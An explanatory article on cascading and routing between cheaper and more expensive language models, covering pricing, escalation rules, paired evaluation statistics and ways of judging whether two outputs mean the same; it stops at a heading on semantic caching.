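# Cascading small and large language models: when a cheaper model's output can stand in for a larger model's

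## What model cascades and routers are

Companies that build large language models usually sell several at different prices, and the cheap one is often good enough for routine requests. Model cascades and routers are two ways to take advantage of this. A cascade runs the cheap model first and calls the expensive one only if some check rejects the cheap model's answer. A router picks one of the two from the request alone, before either has run. The cheaper model is usually called the "small model" and the more expensive one the "large model". Companies seldom publish the real sizes, so price has to serve as the guide.

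### Why the prices differ

A model's size is its number of parameters, the values set during training. A computer runs the text through these values to produce each fragment of an answer, so a larger model generally needs more arithmetic and more memory on expensive chips for every word. The list price is also a commercial decision and can change while the model stays the same. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing* shows that the price of Gemini 4 Carbon doubled on December 1, 2026, when a promotion ended.

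Providers bill by the token, a fragment of text that Anthropic's *Pricing* puts at roughly four characters, or three quarters of an English word. They charge one rate for the tokens a model reads (the request and any accompanying instructions and documents) and a higher rate for the tokens it writes. OpenAI also charges a reduced rate for text it has recently processed and stored in a prompt cache, and the bill is the sum of the three charges. In Anthropic's example of a coding session, a model that costs $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written reads 50,000 tokens and writes 15,000. Reading costs $0.25 and writing costs $0.375, so the written tokens are less than a quarter of the total but account for 60% of the token bill.

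The prices below are per million tokens in early December 2026. They come from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and *Claude Haiku 5.5*, and Google Cloud's price list.

| Provider | Large model (read / written) | Small model (read / written) | Price ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra: $8 / $40 | GPT-6.2 Sol: $2 / $10 | 4 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2: $8 / $40 | Claude Haiku 5.5: $0.10 / $0.50 | 80 |
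| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon: $4 / $20 | Gemini 3.8 Flash: $0.75 / $3.75 | 5.3 |

Large models that cost 4 times as much as the small model lead to very different decisions from those that cost 80 times as much, and neither ratio is fixed. Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much once a prompt passes 100,000 tokens, which cuts Anthropic's ratio from 80 to 16. Gemini 3.8 Flash doubles in price on January 1, 2027.

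List prices can also mislead, because two models may use different numbers of tokens for the same job. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, found that the new Haiku uses about 1.25 times as many tokens as its predecessor for the same long prompt. He also had it draw a pelican on a bicycle at different levels of "effort", a setting that controls how much the model reasons in writing before it answers. Providers charge for that reasoning; Google's *Gemini Developer API pricing*, for example, states this explicitly. The drawing cost 0.094 cents at the lowest effort and 3.38 cents at the highest, 36 times as much. For 3.38 cents, Fable 5.2 would write about 850 tokens, enough for many complete answers. A small model that reasons at length can therefore cost more than a large model that answers briefly.

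### One request, followed through each system

Suppose an online shop uses language models to answer its mail, and a customer asks whether she can still return a lamp she bought five weeks ago. The shop's software attaches the return policy, which allows a refund within 30 days and store credit within 60.

In a cascade, the software sends the email and the policy to the small model, which drafts a reply telling the customer that it is too late for a refund but she can have store credit. Before the reply goes out, the software runs an acceptance check, a test of the small model's output that usually produces a score. The check might draw several replies and compare them to see whether they agree, or pass the draft to a separate grading model. If the output is a program, the check might run the code. Suppose the draft scores 0.83, and the shop keeps the small model's output when the score is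 above a threshold of 0.75. The reply then goes to the customer, and the large model never runs.

If the draft had scored 0.60, the software would have escalated, sending the same email and policy to the large model and mailing its reply instead. When that happens, the customer waits for both models, and the shop pays for both and for the check. If the two models read and write equal amounts, the discarded draft adds about 1% to the price of the large model's reply at Anthropic's price ratio and 25% at OpenAI's. The share of requests that go on to the large model is the escalation rate, which many papers call the deferral rate.

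The check can fail in two ways. If the small model miscounts the weeks and promises a refund, and the check still gives the draft 0.83, the customer gets a wrong answer and nobody notices. If the check rejects a good draft, the shop pays for a second reply it did not need, and that reply may even be worse. An escalation is a rescue if it turns a wrong answer right and a harm if it turns a right answer wrong. Harms happen because large models sometimes make mistakes on requests that the small model got right.

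A router would read the lamp email, estimate whether the small model can handle it, and send it to one model, whose reply goes straight to the customer. The shop pays for one reply and the customer waits for one. But the router chooses before there is an answer to check, so if the small model miscounts the weeks, no later step can catch the mistake. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) describes how routers make the estimate. Some use rough signs of difficulty, such as the length of the request or the rarity of its words. Others use a classifier that has learned from past requests which model tends to succeed on which kind. Routers can use a threshold as cascades do, but they apply it to a score for the request instead of a score for an answer.

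Many working systems combine routing and cascading. Moslem and Kelleher describe a common arrangement in which a classifier first chooses a model, and the query can still be escalated to a larger one if the answer doesn't meet a threshold.

Writers use these names inconsistently. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models*, classify routers as "ensemble before inference" and cascades as "ensemble after inference" (inference means running a model). Many writers call both routing. The newsletter writer pakodas, in *State of LLM Routers in 2026*, lists FrugalGPT among the earliest routing papers, although that paper describes a cascade. A system is a cascade if it already has a model's answer when it makes its choice, and a router if it does not.

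### Where the idea came from and who uses it

The idea of using less computation on easy cases predates language models. In 1970 the computer scientist C. K. Chow studied classifiers that may decline to answer, such as machines that read printed characters. He showed that the best rule is to answer only when the probability of the likeliest class clears a threshold. No other rule makes fewer errors for the same share of rejections. The proof assumes that the classifier's probabilities are correct, an assumption that causes considerable trouble for language models. In 2001 Paul Viola and Michael Jones built a face detector as a cascade of 38 stages. It ran a simple test on every small window of a photograph, then stricter tests on the windows that remained. Almost no windows contain a face, so the detector computed only about ten of its more than 6,000 features for an average window. Its early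 stages could only reject windows, and a face had to pass every stage. In a language-model cascade the small model's answer can be final, so the check has to recognise good answers as well as reject obviously bad ones. Such cascades arrived in 2023 with FrugalGPT, from Stanford University, and in the same year researchers were training routers to predict which model would answer correctly.

By late 2026 the large providers describe this division of labour in their documents, but they often leave the routing to the customer. Anthropic's pricing guide recommends Haiku for simple tasks, the mid-priced Sonnet for most production work and Opus for the hardest reasoning. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the one for everyday work. Anthropic also recommends Haiku 5.5 for routing, or for handling well-defined subtasks of a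 job that a larger model has planned.

The clearest automatic router in these documents is used for safety rather than to save money. Anthropic runs safeguards that flag requests to Fable 5.2 about cybersecurity or biology. In most Claude applications, a flagged cybersecurity request goes to an older model, Opus 4.8, and a flagged biology request goes to Opus 5. Developers who call Fable 5.2 from their own software have to set up this fallback themselves. The fallback models are used because they are less capable, so a router can follow whatever rule its owner chooses.

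Outside the model makers, evidence of routing comes mostly from product announcements, which pakodas collects. Vercel, a web-hosting company, lets customers write routing rules into the gateway through which their software reaches models. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, keeps a large model and a cheaper "sidekick" active together throughout a task. Splunk, which makes monitoring software, recommends using the cheapest model that can reliably do each step of a workflow. OpenRouter's Fusion is listed with these products but belongs in a different category. It sends one request to several top models and has a judge combine their answers, which costs more than using a single large model. The announcements are decent evidence that the practice has spread, but not of how well it works.

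### Three meanings of "stand in"

In all of these systems, the decision is whether the small model's output can stand in for the large model's. People use "stand in" in at least three senses.

The strictest standard is that the small model gives the same output as the large one. This fits when there is no list of right answers and the large model is the best reference available, or when other software depends on the output the large model used to produce. "Same" has to be defined before anyone can measure it, because two replies to the lamp email could tell the customer the same thing in almost entirely different words. The standard also treats the large model's output as correct, so a small model scores well for repeating the large model's mistakes and loses points for correcting them.

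A looser meaning is that the small model gives an equally good output, and whether it does depends on who judges. Chen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of label for training routers, those that mark each model's answer as satisfactory or not and those that record which of two answers is better. A short, accurate reply about the lamp is satisfactory, but it could easily lose a comparison to a warmer one that says the same and explains how to claim the credit. A router trained on the first kind of label would send the email to the small model, while one trained on the second might well send it to the large one, even though both were working as intended. RouteLLM, one of the best-known routers, learned mainly from comparisons, using judgments from a language model and votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' replies. Moslem and Kelleher also describe a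 later system, Meta-Router, which starts from the premise that such preference data is plentiful but biased, while reliable quality labels are scarce.

The last meaning concerns the job as a whole: the small model's output leads to the same final result. If the small model first asks a customer for an order number that the shop already has, its reply is worse than the large model's, but she ends up with the same store credit. The reverse can happen in longer work, where an early answer that looks plausible can lead the later steps astray. pakodas uses this meaning in proposing that companies measure cost per accepted task instead of cost per token. A coding agent on a cheap model may retry, fail its tests, escalate and finally succeed at a higher total price than a large model that got it right the first time. The example is invented and comes with no data. This outcome is clearly possible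 when the large model's price is 4 times the small model's, but much harder to reach when it is 80 times.

Much of the disagreement in the literature about how far small models can be trusted comes from mixing these meanings. Suppose a large model and a small model answer the same 100 questions. The large one gets 90 right, the small one gets 88 right, and they are both right on 82. The small model is then right alone on 6 questions, the large one is right alone on 8, and both are wrong on 4. If the small model has to give the same answer as the large one, it can stand in on 82 to 86 questions, depending on how often they make the same mistakes. If its answer has to be correct, it can stand in on 88. If its answer only has to be no worse than the large model's, it can stand in on 92. Three papers could report these figures about the same two models and appear to contradict one another. None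 of the figures measures the effect on the final result, either. If a person reads every reply before it goes out, the small model's 12 errors may take up some of that person's time and never reach a customer.

How much these meanings differ depends on the task. When a question has one checkable answer, as in arithmetic, all correct outputs agree, so the meanings differ only when a model makes a mistake. In open-ended writing, two excellent answers may have little in common. Chen and colleagues tabulate 25 routing methods and list 8 as serving only tasks with a checkable answer. Results from those 8 are little help in judging whether a small model could take over the shop's mail.

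## Measuring whether the small model is good enough

A shop that answers its mail with language models can test whether the small one is good enough on a sample of that mail. Both models answer the sample, and someone grades the answers. The results show how much accuracy the shop would lose by using the small model, and on which requests. Published test scores aren't enough to decide this, because they come from other people's questions and averages don't show which requests each model gets wrong.

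### Collecting and grading the answers

The sample should be drawn at random from recent mail, so that common and odd requests appear in their real proportions. Public test sets come with correct answers, but they can differ from the requests a service receives. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, describe how the software company Verint chose a new model for a question-answering service that handles 5.3 million chats a month. They found that public sets were large but often a poor match for their customers' business. Their own set had only 51 questions because people had little time to check answers.

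Both models then answer every request, each with the instructions and settings it would have in live use. Giving both the same settings can be unfair. Casey and colleagues nearly rejected a good candidate, the open model Qwen3-32B, because it kept breaking the required output format, but adding a few examples to the instructions fixed the problem. *MetroLLM-Bench* (Hendriks, 2026) tested models as the software of a metro ticket kiosk. Under common settings, the open model Qwen3.8-27B scored 3.6 points below the older Qwen3.5-27B, but only 0.9 below when each ran with the settings that suited it best. The shop should tune settings on a separate batch of mail. Otherwise, it will pick settings that happen to suit the emails it is about to grade.

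The grader should see the answers in random order and without the models' names. Deciding beforehand what counts as correct also helps. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, compared successive versions of OpenAI's GPT models on a test of following instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 when the checker required the exact format, but only 0.04 points below when it ignored surface differences. Those differences would cause errors in software that reads the output, but a customer reading an email would hardly notice them. Graders also disagree about content. At Verint, one answer to a bank customer included when to expect a provisional refund but left out the 45 days the bank has to investigate. One grader marked it correct and two marked it incomplete.

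### The two-by-two table

Suppose the sample has 1,000 requests, each with one checkable answer, such as the amount a customer can get back. The grades go into a table showing which models answered correctly.

| | Large model right | Large model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Small model right** | 730 | 50 | 780 |
| **Small model wrong** | 150 | 70 | 220 |
| **Total** | 880 | 120 | 1,000 |

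The two models give the same wrong answer on 40 of the 70 requests that both get wrong. Several percentages follow, and each measures something different.

| Figure | Requests counted | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 78% | 730 + 50 | How often is the small model right? |
| 88% | 730 + 150 | How often is the large model right? |
| 77% | 730 + 40 | How often do the two outputs match? |
| 85% | 730 + 50 + 70 | How often is the small model no worse than the large one? |
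| 93% | 730 + 50 + 150 | How often is at least one of them right? |

The 77% agreement rate is close to the small model's 78% accuracy only by coincidence, because the matching outputs include 40 shared mistakes and leave out 50 requests on which the small model was right and the large one wrong. The 85% overstates how often customers get a right answer, because both models are wrong in 70 of those 850 cases. A system that chooses between these two sets of answers could be right on at most 93% of requests.

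Different tables can give the same two averages. Another pair of models could also score 78% and 88%, with both right on 780 items, only the large one right on 100, and neither right on 120. The small model would then never be right where the large one is wrong, so a cascade could save money but could not raise accuracy above the large model's 88%.

Models often make the same mistakes. On a question with four options, two models that pick wrong options at random will pick the same one a third of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agree more often than that when both are wrong, especially if they come from the same developer, are similar in size, or are highly accurate. On a test of Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that fail a question choose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.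 The match rate is therefore likely to make the small model look better than it is when both models come from the same company.

Matching outputs still save grading work, because they get the same grade and so can't affect the gap between the models. A team short of graders can check only the 230 pairs that differ and still measure the 10-point gap exactly. To estimate how often both models are wrong, it also needs to grade a sample of the matching pairs, since comparing outputs can't separate the 730 right answers from the 40 shared mistakes. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) treats agreement between models as weak evidence of correctness and disagreement as a strong reason to check. Its example is a wrong translation that went unnoticed until a second model, tried because it was cheaper, disagreed with the first.

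### How certain the gap is

Another thousand emails would give a slightly different gap. To estimate how much it would vary, we can score each email +1 if only the large model was right, −1 if only the small one was, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the gap, (150 − 50) / 1,000 = 0.10. The average squared score is 200 / 1,000 = 0.20, so the variance is 0.20 − 0.10² = 0.19 and the standard error is √(0.19 / 1,000), or about 1.4 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gap, from about 7.3 to 12.7 points.

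Miller recommends this question-by-question comparison in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). Treating 78% and 88% as results from two unrelated samples would widen the interval to 6.7 to 13.3 points, and the shop would need about 1,460 emails per model to narrow it again. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) explains McNemar's test for pairs of classifiers. The test uses only the 200 requests on which exactly one model was right. These split 150 to 50, whereas equally good models would split them about 100 each way, like coin tosses, with a standard deviation of 7.

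With only 100 emails in the same proportions, the interval would run from 1.5 to 18.5 points, and the shop couldn't tell whether the loss was trivial or severe. Small samples also make it easy to find "no significant difference", which doesn't show that the two models are equally good. It is safer to decide beforehand how large a loss is acceptable, and to adopt the small model only if the whole interval falls within that limit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) takes the same precaution. If the shop would accept a loss of 5 points, an interval that starts at 7.3 rules out using the small model alone.

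The calculation assumes the emails are independent. If forty customers write about the same recalled lamp, the sample contains one problem forty times, and the true interval is wider than the calculated one. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for these statistics, notes that standard errors can more than triple when they account for repeated answers to the same question.

The interval also assumes that the grades are right, which is doubtful when a language model does the grading. Casey and colleagues compared their best automatic grader with human judgments on the internal questions. It passed 37 of the 40 answers that people judged correct and 5 of the 14 that they judged wrong. If a grader passes 90% of right answers and 37% of wrong ones, it will pass about 78% of the small model's answers and 84% of the large model's, so a true gap of 10 points looks like one of about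 5. The gap shrinks by a factor equal to the difference between the grader's two pass rates, here 0.53. A hand-graded subset is enough to estimate that factor and correct the gap, provided the grader passes right and wrong answers at the same rates for both models.

### Running the large model twice

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same model can answer the same email differently. Some of the disagreement between a small and a large model therefore comes from this randomness. To find out how much, evaluators can run the large model on the sample again and compare its two sets of answers.

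Suppose two runs of the large model are both right on 830 requests, only the first is right on 50, only the second on 50, and neither on 70, with the same wrong answer on 50 of those 70. The large model then matches itself on 88% of requests. It is fairer to compare the small model's 77% with that figure than with 100%, which makes the gap 11 points instead of 23. The 50 requests that only the small model got right are also less impressive, because the large model may usually get them right and have happened to miss them, and a second run of it gains 50 as well. The 93% ceiling is less meaningful too, since a perfect chooser between the two runs of the large model would also reach 93%.

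*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes such a test on two samples of the same model, where any difference must be noise. The amount of noise depends on the model and the version of the test. In *DecoyCount* (2026), a counting test that ran each model three times, the standard deviation of the score ranged from 0.19 points for GPT-6 Astra to 2.47 for Kimi K3. Two single runs need to differ by about 2.8 standard deviations before the difference means much, which is half a point at the low end of that range and almost 7 points at the high end. Settings meant to remove randomness don't always do so. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five older models ten times on eight tasks under such settings and saw accuracy vary by up to 15% between runs.

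Xu and Wu measured how misleading a single run can be about individual requests. They ran each of 900 questions 50 times on each of three successive GPT models, and counted a question as reliably changed between two versions if its success rate moved by at least 20 points and the change passed a statistical test. They then drew one answer per question at random from each model, to simulate running everything once. Across the three pairs of versions, 396 questions appeared to flip between right and wrong, but only 207 of those flips matched a reliable change in the same direction. The single answers missed or reversed the other 250 of the 457 reliable changes. One run per model is therefore decent for estimating the average gap, whose interval already allows for this randomness, but poor for deciding which emails the small model can't handle.

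In the same data, the average score on hard mathematics rose by 7.3 points from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, yet GPT-5.5 did reliably worse on 6% of the questions. The percentages don't carry over to a small and a large model answering mail, because these are successive flagship models and the questions were chosen to leave room for change. But the results make it unlikely that all losses from switching models are due to chance.

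### Rescue and harm

A loss of 10 points is too much for the shop, so it considers escalating some of its mail. In the table, the 150 requests that only the large model got right are possible rescues, and the 50 that only the small model got right are possible harms. Escalating any of the other 800 costs money without changing whether the customer gets the right answer.

Suppose the shop can escalate at most 150 of every 1,000 requests. In *Signed Rescue Routing*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that expected accuracy is highest when it escalates the requests with the greatest chance of rescue minus chance of harm. Both chances are those the system can estimate once it has the small model's output but before it calls the large model.

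Escalating a request changes the expected number of right answers by its chance of rescue minus its chance of harm. The cascade's expected score is therefore the small model's score plus the sum of these differences over the escalated requests. If a selection of 150 requests includes one with a smaller difference than a request it leaves out, swapping the two raises the expected score and keeps the number of escalations the same. Repeating such swaps turns any selection into the 150 requests with the largest differences, so no other selection can have a higher expected score.

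The chance of rescue minus the chance of harm equals the large model's chance of being right minus the small model's, because cases in which both models are right cancel out. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) had already derived the rule in that form, with escalation justified when the expected drop in errors is worth more than the cost of calling the second model. *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (2023) credits Mozannar and Sontag with a version for systems that can hand a case to an expert, and describes it as a generalisation of Chow's 1970 rule. Wang and colleagues mainly add a way to learn the difference, using one small predictor for rescues and another for harms.

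Many cascades use a simpler rule and escalate when the small model is probably wrong. Suppose a shop receives two kinds of email. The first kind asks for a delivery date that appears nowhere in the shop's documents. The small model gets 60% of these wrong, but the large model can only guess too, so escalating 100 of them corrects 8 answers and spoils 3 on average, a net gain of 5. The second kind requires counting days. The small model gets only 30% of these wrong, but the large model is nearly always right, so escalating 100 of them corrects 28 answers and spoils 2 on average, a net gain of 26. The simpler rule favors escalating the first kind because the small model is wrong on it more often, even though escalating the second kind gains more.

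Even a perfect detector of the small model's errors doesn't solve this problem. In the 1,000-request example, it would flag 220 requests. Escalating 150 of those at random would fix about 102 on average, bringing the cascade's accuracy to 88.2%. Escalating the 150 fixable requests instead would bring it to 93%.

The plain rule ranks requests correctly when the large model is equally likely to be right on all of them, because only the small model's chance of error then varies. It also does little damage when the requests it puts in the wrong order have similar gaps between the two models' chances of being right. The rule is more worrying for related models that share many mistakes, because they fail together on the hard requests where the small model's confidence is lowest.

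The argument does not depend on the experiments in *Signed Rescue Routing*, and it is better not to rely on them. The results reported at 25% escalation imply that about 17% of requests were rescued, but only 12.4% of the test requests were rescuable. The rule also needs more data than the plain one, because someone has to grade both models on the same requests. The shop's sample has only 50 harms to learn from, and some of those are probably due to luck.

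### Replacing a commercial model in practice

*Scaling Down to Scale Up* (Irugalbandara, Mahendra and colleagues, 2023) made an early comparison on a live product, the productivity app myca.ai, which used GPT-4 to write each user a short morning "pep talk" about the day's tasks. The researchers generated the same message with 29 small open-weight models and had users and students rate the results without knowing which model wrote them. GPT-4 averaged 5.9, and the best small model, a compressed 7-billion-parameter Vicuna, averaged 5.6. Running the small models on a rented machine cost 5 to 29 times less than using GPT-4, assuming the machine was busy 80% of the time.

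The study gives no confidence interval for that gap of 0.3. Vicuna was also the top scorer of 29 on the same ratings used to measure the gap, and a top score picked this way tends to be too high. The ratings may also not reflect the company's instructions, which set a limit of four sentences and told the model not to list tasks one by one. The printed Vicuna sample has nine sentences and lists the tasks one by one, and the GPT-4 sample has six sentences.

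Casey and colleagues simulated many plausible error rates for their automatic grader and calculated the gap between models under each. Qwen3-32B, in their lowest price tier, was right more often than the existing model, Claude 3 Haiku, by 9.8 points on the internal questions (90% interval 4.2 to 16.2) and by 6.4 points on a public test set. Their calculation probably understates the gaps, because it starts by giving every answer an even chance of being right, which pulls all the estimates towards 50%. It estimates that Qwen3-32B got 61% of the internal questions right, while the grader's pass rate of 82%, corrected for its average error rates, implies about 84%. Verint made Qwen3-32B its main replacement. But Claude 3 Haiku was the small model of its own family and came out about a year before Qwen3-32B, so the improvement probably comes more from that year of progress than from size.

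Hendriks's kiosk test comes closer to a small model standing in for a large one. He trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on 600 good examples from larger models, then tested it on 238 cases not used in training. On the checks that need no judgment, such as whether the fare is right, it scored 91.3 against 91.4 for GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning effort. The paired gap was −0.05 points, with a 95% interval from −1.80 to +1.70, so the small model is probably no more than about 2 points worse on these checks. The task is narrow, however, and a fixed script with no language model scored 84.6. GPT-5.4 also ran only once, so its variation between runs is unknown. The small model fell about a point behind when the score included the quality of the replies, and it lost ground mainly on questions involving time, such as service hours.

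## Comparing two outputs for sameness

Counting how often two models' outputs match is easy when the answer is a single amount, but comparing two replies to the lamp email requires a rule for what counts as a match. Software can compare their wording, meaning or effect. The comparisons that take little compute miss differences that matter to the customer.

### Comparing the words

Exact match checks whether two pieces of text are identical. It takes almost no compute, but it treats "$45" and "45 dollars" as different answers. Normalised match removes such differences before comparing, for example by putting everything in lower case, dropping punctuation and writing numbers in one format. The rules need some care, since a rule that drops all punctuation would make $4.50 match $450.

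Exact comparison works poorly on free text. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (Xin and Abouelseoud, 2026) looked for customer-support tweets in which Amazon or Comcast had given the same answer twice. Exact comparison missed most of the duplicates because the companies put customers' names and order numbers into their stock replies.

Overlap scores give partial credit to outputs that share some of their wording. *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades* (Soiffer, Kolawole and Smith, 2025) describes the common ones, which all run from 0 to 1. BLEU measures how many of the short word sequences in one text also occur in the other. ROUGE-N counts shared sequences of N words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order. These scores need no model, so they also take very little compute.

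Suppose the large model writes, "You can return the lamp for store credit within 60 days of purchase." The table compares three other replies with this sentence.

| Other reply | ROUGE-1 | BLEU | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| You can return the lamp for store credit within 30 days of purchase. | 0.92 | 0.76 | No |
| You cannot return the lamp for store credit within 60 days of purchase. | 0.92 | 0.84 | No |
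| We'll gladly give you store credit if you send it back no later than 60 days after you bought it. | 0.30 | 0 | Yes |

ROUGE-1 is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts. The reply with the wrong figure and the original have 13 words each and share 12, so the reply scores 24/26. The faithful rewrite shares only 5 words with the original and scores 10/33. BLEU combines the proportions of one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that match. The rewrite has no three-word sequence in common with the original, so it scores zero. No cut-off on either score would accept the good reply and reject the two bad ones.

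Measures of word overlap often rate a reversed sentence as closer to the original than a faithful rewrite, because a writer can reverse a sentence by changing one word but has to replace most of the words to restate it. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, measured this on a small set of instructions, dividing the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number that appear in either. Reversed instructions scored about 0.72 against the originals, and faithful rewrites about 0.06.

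### Comparing embeddings

An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. Cosine similarity treats two embeddings as arrows and takes the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. Comparing embeddings in bulk is fast. In *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* (Kulkarni, Harkare and Suresh Babu, 2026), searching 499,000 stored embeddings for the closest match typically took about half a millisecond.

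Embeddings can identify a paraphrase that shares few words with the original, but they are poor at detecting a reversal of meaning. Frias changed "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" to "Administer the study drug", and the two instructions had a cosine similarity of 0.9608. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a long sentence about grants had a similarity of 0.96 with a version that added the words "very well" and 0.98 with its negation. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) attributes this to the usual definition of semantic similarity, which is mainly about topic, and a sentence has the same topic as its negation.

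Embeddings are no better at detecting changed numbers. Frias tested a working safety check that compares a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm if their similarity falls below 0.60. The check missed all 56 edits that changed the meaning, scoring each at least 0.83. On a test set of 30 such edits and 10 faithful rewrites, an instruction with a changed quantity scored as closer to the original than a faithful rewrite in 93% of comparisons. The sets are small and come from one project, but the failure rates are high.

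The embeddings do contain some of the missing information. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared the same number of words with the original, the two best of nine model configurations put the paraphrase closer to the original 79% to 90% of the time. Real outputs aren't matched this way, so Frias tried to correct for wording by fitting a rule that combined the cosine score with the word overlap, then tested it on two other sets of texts. The rule's accuracy, averaged over faithful and altered texts, was 75% on one set, compared with 50% for guessing. It was only 53% on the other set, which came from a separate writing session.

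### Why a cut-off of 0.9 does not carry over

Many tools still compare a cosine score with a fixed cut-off. Frias read the code of several and found cut-offs from 0.30 to 0.95. LlamaIndex, a library for building language-model applications, has an evaluator that by default counts an answer as correct if its similarity to the reference is at least 0.8. On Frias's examples, this evaluator accepted between 43% and 85% of wrong answers, depending on the embedding model.

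Embedding models use different parts of the similarity scale. Kulkarni and colleagues found that randomly paired requests have an average similarity of about 0 under MiniLM and 0.69 to 0.76 under gte-base. A cut-off of 0.55 accepted 51% to 60% of requests on two sets under MiniLM, and every request under gte-base. A score of 0.9 is therefore far above chance under MiniLM but much closer to it under gte-base. They moved the gte-base cut-off to 0.85, the equivalent point in that model's range, but the share of accepted requests still differed between the models by up to 19 percentage points.

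The right cut-off also depends on the task. *KGCache* (2026), a system that reuses retrieved facts for similar questions, uses 0.95 on one set of questions and 0.90 on another. Frias found that even with one model and one task, the best cut-off typically differed by 0.26 between pairs with similar wording and pairs with different wording. A team that uses cosine scores has to choose the cut-off on its own hand-graded pairs, and choose it again whenever it changes the embedding model.

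### Entailment in both directions

An embedding model usually processes each text separately, while an entailment model reads two texts together and estimates whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Two outputs mean the same if each implies the other. Checking both directions takes two runs of a fairly small model, which still requires little compute.

Two outputs mean the same thing only if each implies the other. "You can have store credit, and we'll pay the postage" implies "You can have store credit", but the reverse doesn't hold, and the shop may never have agreed to pay postage. Checking only for contradictions also misses additions like this. In *JuryProbe* (2026), a panel of language-model graders with reference texts accepted 42 of 300 corrupted claims. The added errors did not contradict the references, which didn't mention them.

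There is only weak evidence that entailment reliably detects a "not", though it should. Frias tested an off-the-shelf entailment model on the altered instructions. It ranked an altered instruction as less faithful than a true rewrite 83% of the time on one set and 53% on another (interval 36% to 71%). The second set has only 40 pairs, too few to rule out a useful effect. Still, a good result on one set of texts does not guarantee a good result on another.

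### A language model as judge

A language model can also judge whether two outputs are the same. It receives the question, both outputs and instructions, and answers yes or no. This is the most flexible measure because the instructions can define "same". *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) includes a prompt with instructions to accept 6.69 for 6.7, an equivalent algebraic expression, or another name for the same chemical compound.

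Each judgment requires a model call. At the prices given earlier, a judge that reads 1,000 tokens costs about 0.01 cents on Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.8 cents on Fable 5.2, plus the cost of its output.

Judges accept some wrong answers and reject some correct ones, and the balance varies. In *SLMJury* (2026), 60% to 65% of the three best small judges' errors were acceptances of wrong answers. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge grading legal answers wrongly accepted 0.9% of all answers and wrongly rejected 10.8%, often because a correct answer was less specific than the reference. A team can't assume that its judge is strict or lenient until it has compared some of the judge's verdicts with human ones.

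Judges may also rely on what they already know instead of the reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the reference answers to factual questions with wrong ones and told the judges to grade against the references anyway. On science questions, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The open model Qwen3-30B fell by 49 points without reasoning and by 14 with it, so judges that reason first are probably safer here. This matters when the large model's output is the reference and reflects an unusual company rule, such as a 60-day return period that the judge finds implausible.

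### False passes in TwinRouterBench

Comparing answers with a reference can also reward an answer for looking right. *TwinRouterBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a test of which model is good enough for each step of an agent's work. In 338 of its tasks, a model answers questions from documents or summarises meetings, and a language model grades the results. The researchers read a random sample of the early verdicts and found that the grader had passed answers that resembled the reference but were incorrect or incomplete.

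The researchers replaced the grading rules. The new grader first decides whether the answer fully and correctly resolves the question. It uses the reference as hints about what to cover and checks facts against the documents or the meeting transcript. An answer fails if it contradicts these sources or includes a crucial number, date or vote that they don't support. When the grader is unsure, the answer fails. The researchers also removed questions that lacked supporting passages and tasks that every model failed.

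These rules would catch the wrong figure in the lamp reply, because the return policy contradicts it. It is less clear how well they work overall. The researchers do not report how many of the original passes were wrong, and they checked the new rules against patterns in the same sample where they had found the problem. Failing every uncertain case probably rejects some good answers, but the researchers do not report how often.

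### Comparing what the outputs do

Some outputs, such as programs, can be compared by running them. Comparing their text can mislead, because two programs with hardly any text in common may do the same job, and a one-character change can break a program. TwinRouterBench grades repairs to real software by whether the repaired program passes the official tests for each bug. Testing takes machine time and a safe place to run the code, and it misses any behaviour that the tests don't cover. For example, two versions of the shop's refund calculator could pass the same tests but give different results for purchases made on February 29.

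A tool call is a model's request to run a function with particular arguments, such as issuing $45 of credit on order 4417. Software can compare two calls by checking the function name and each argument. This takes almost no compute and catches a call for $54 instead of $45, however similar the text looks. TwinRouterBench includes such a check for function calls. When the researchers repeated one of the steps checked this way three times with the same model and input, one run failed because the model picked the wrong quantities from the conversation.

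Strict comparison also rejects harmless differences, such as "NYC" for "New York" or an omitted argument that has a default value. Agents can also reach the same result by different routes. One might look up the customer by email and another by order number, and both might then issue the correct credit. Letting each agent work on its own copy of the database and comparing the final states is fairer, but it requires a test system.

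### Semantic caching

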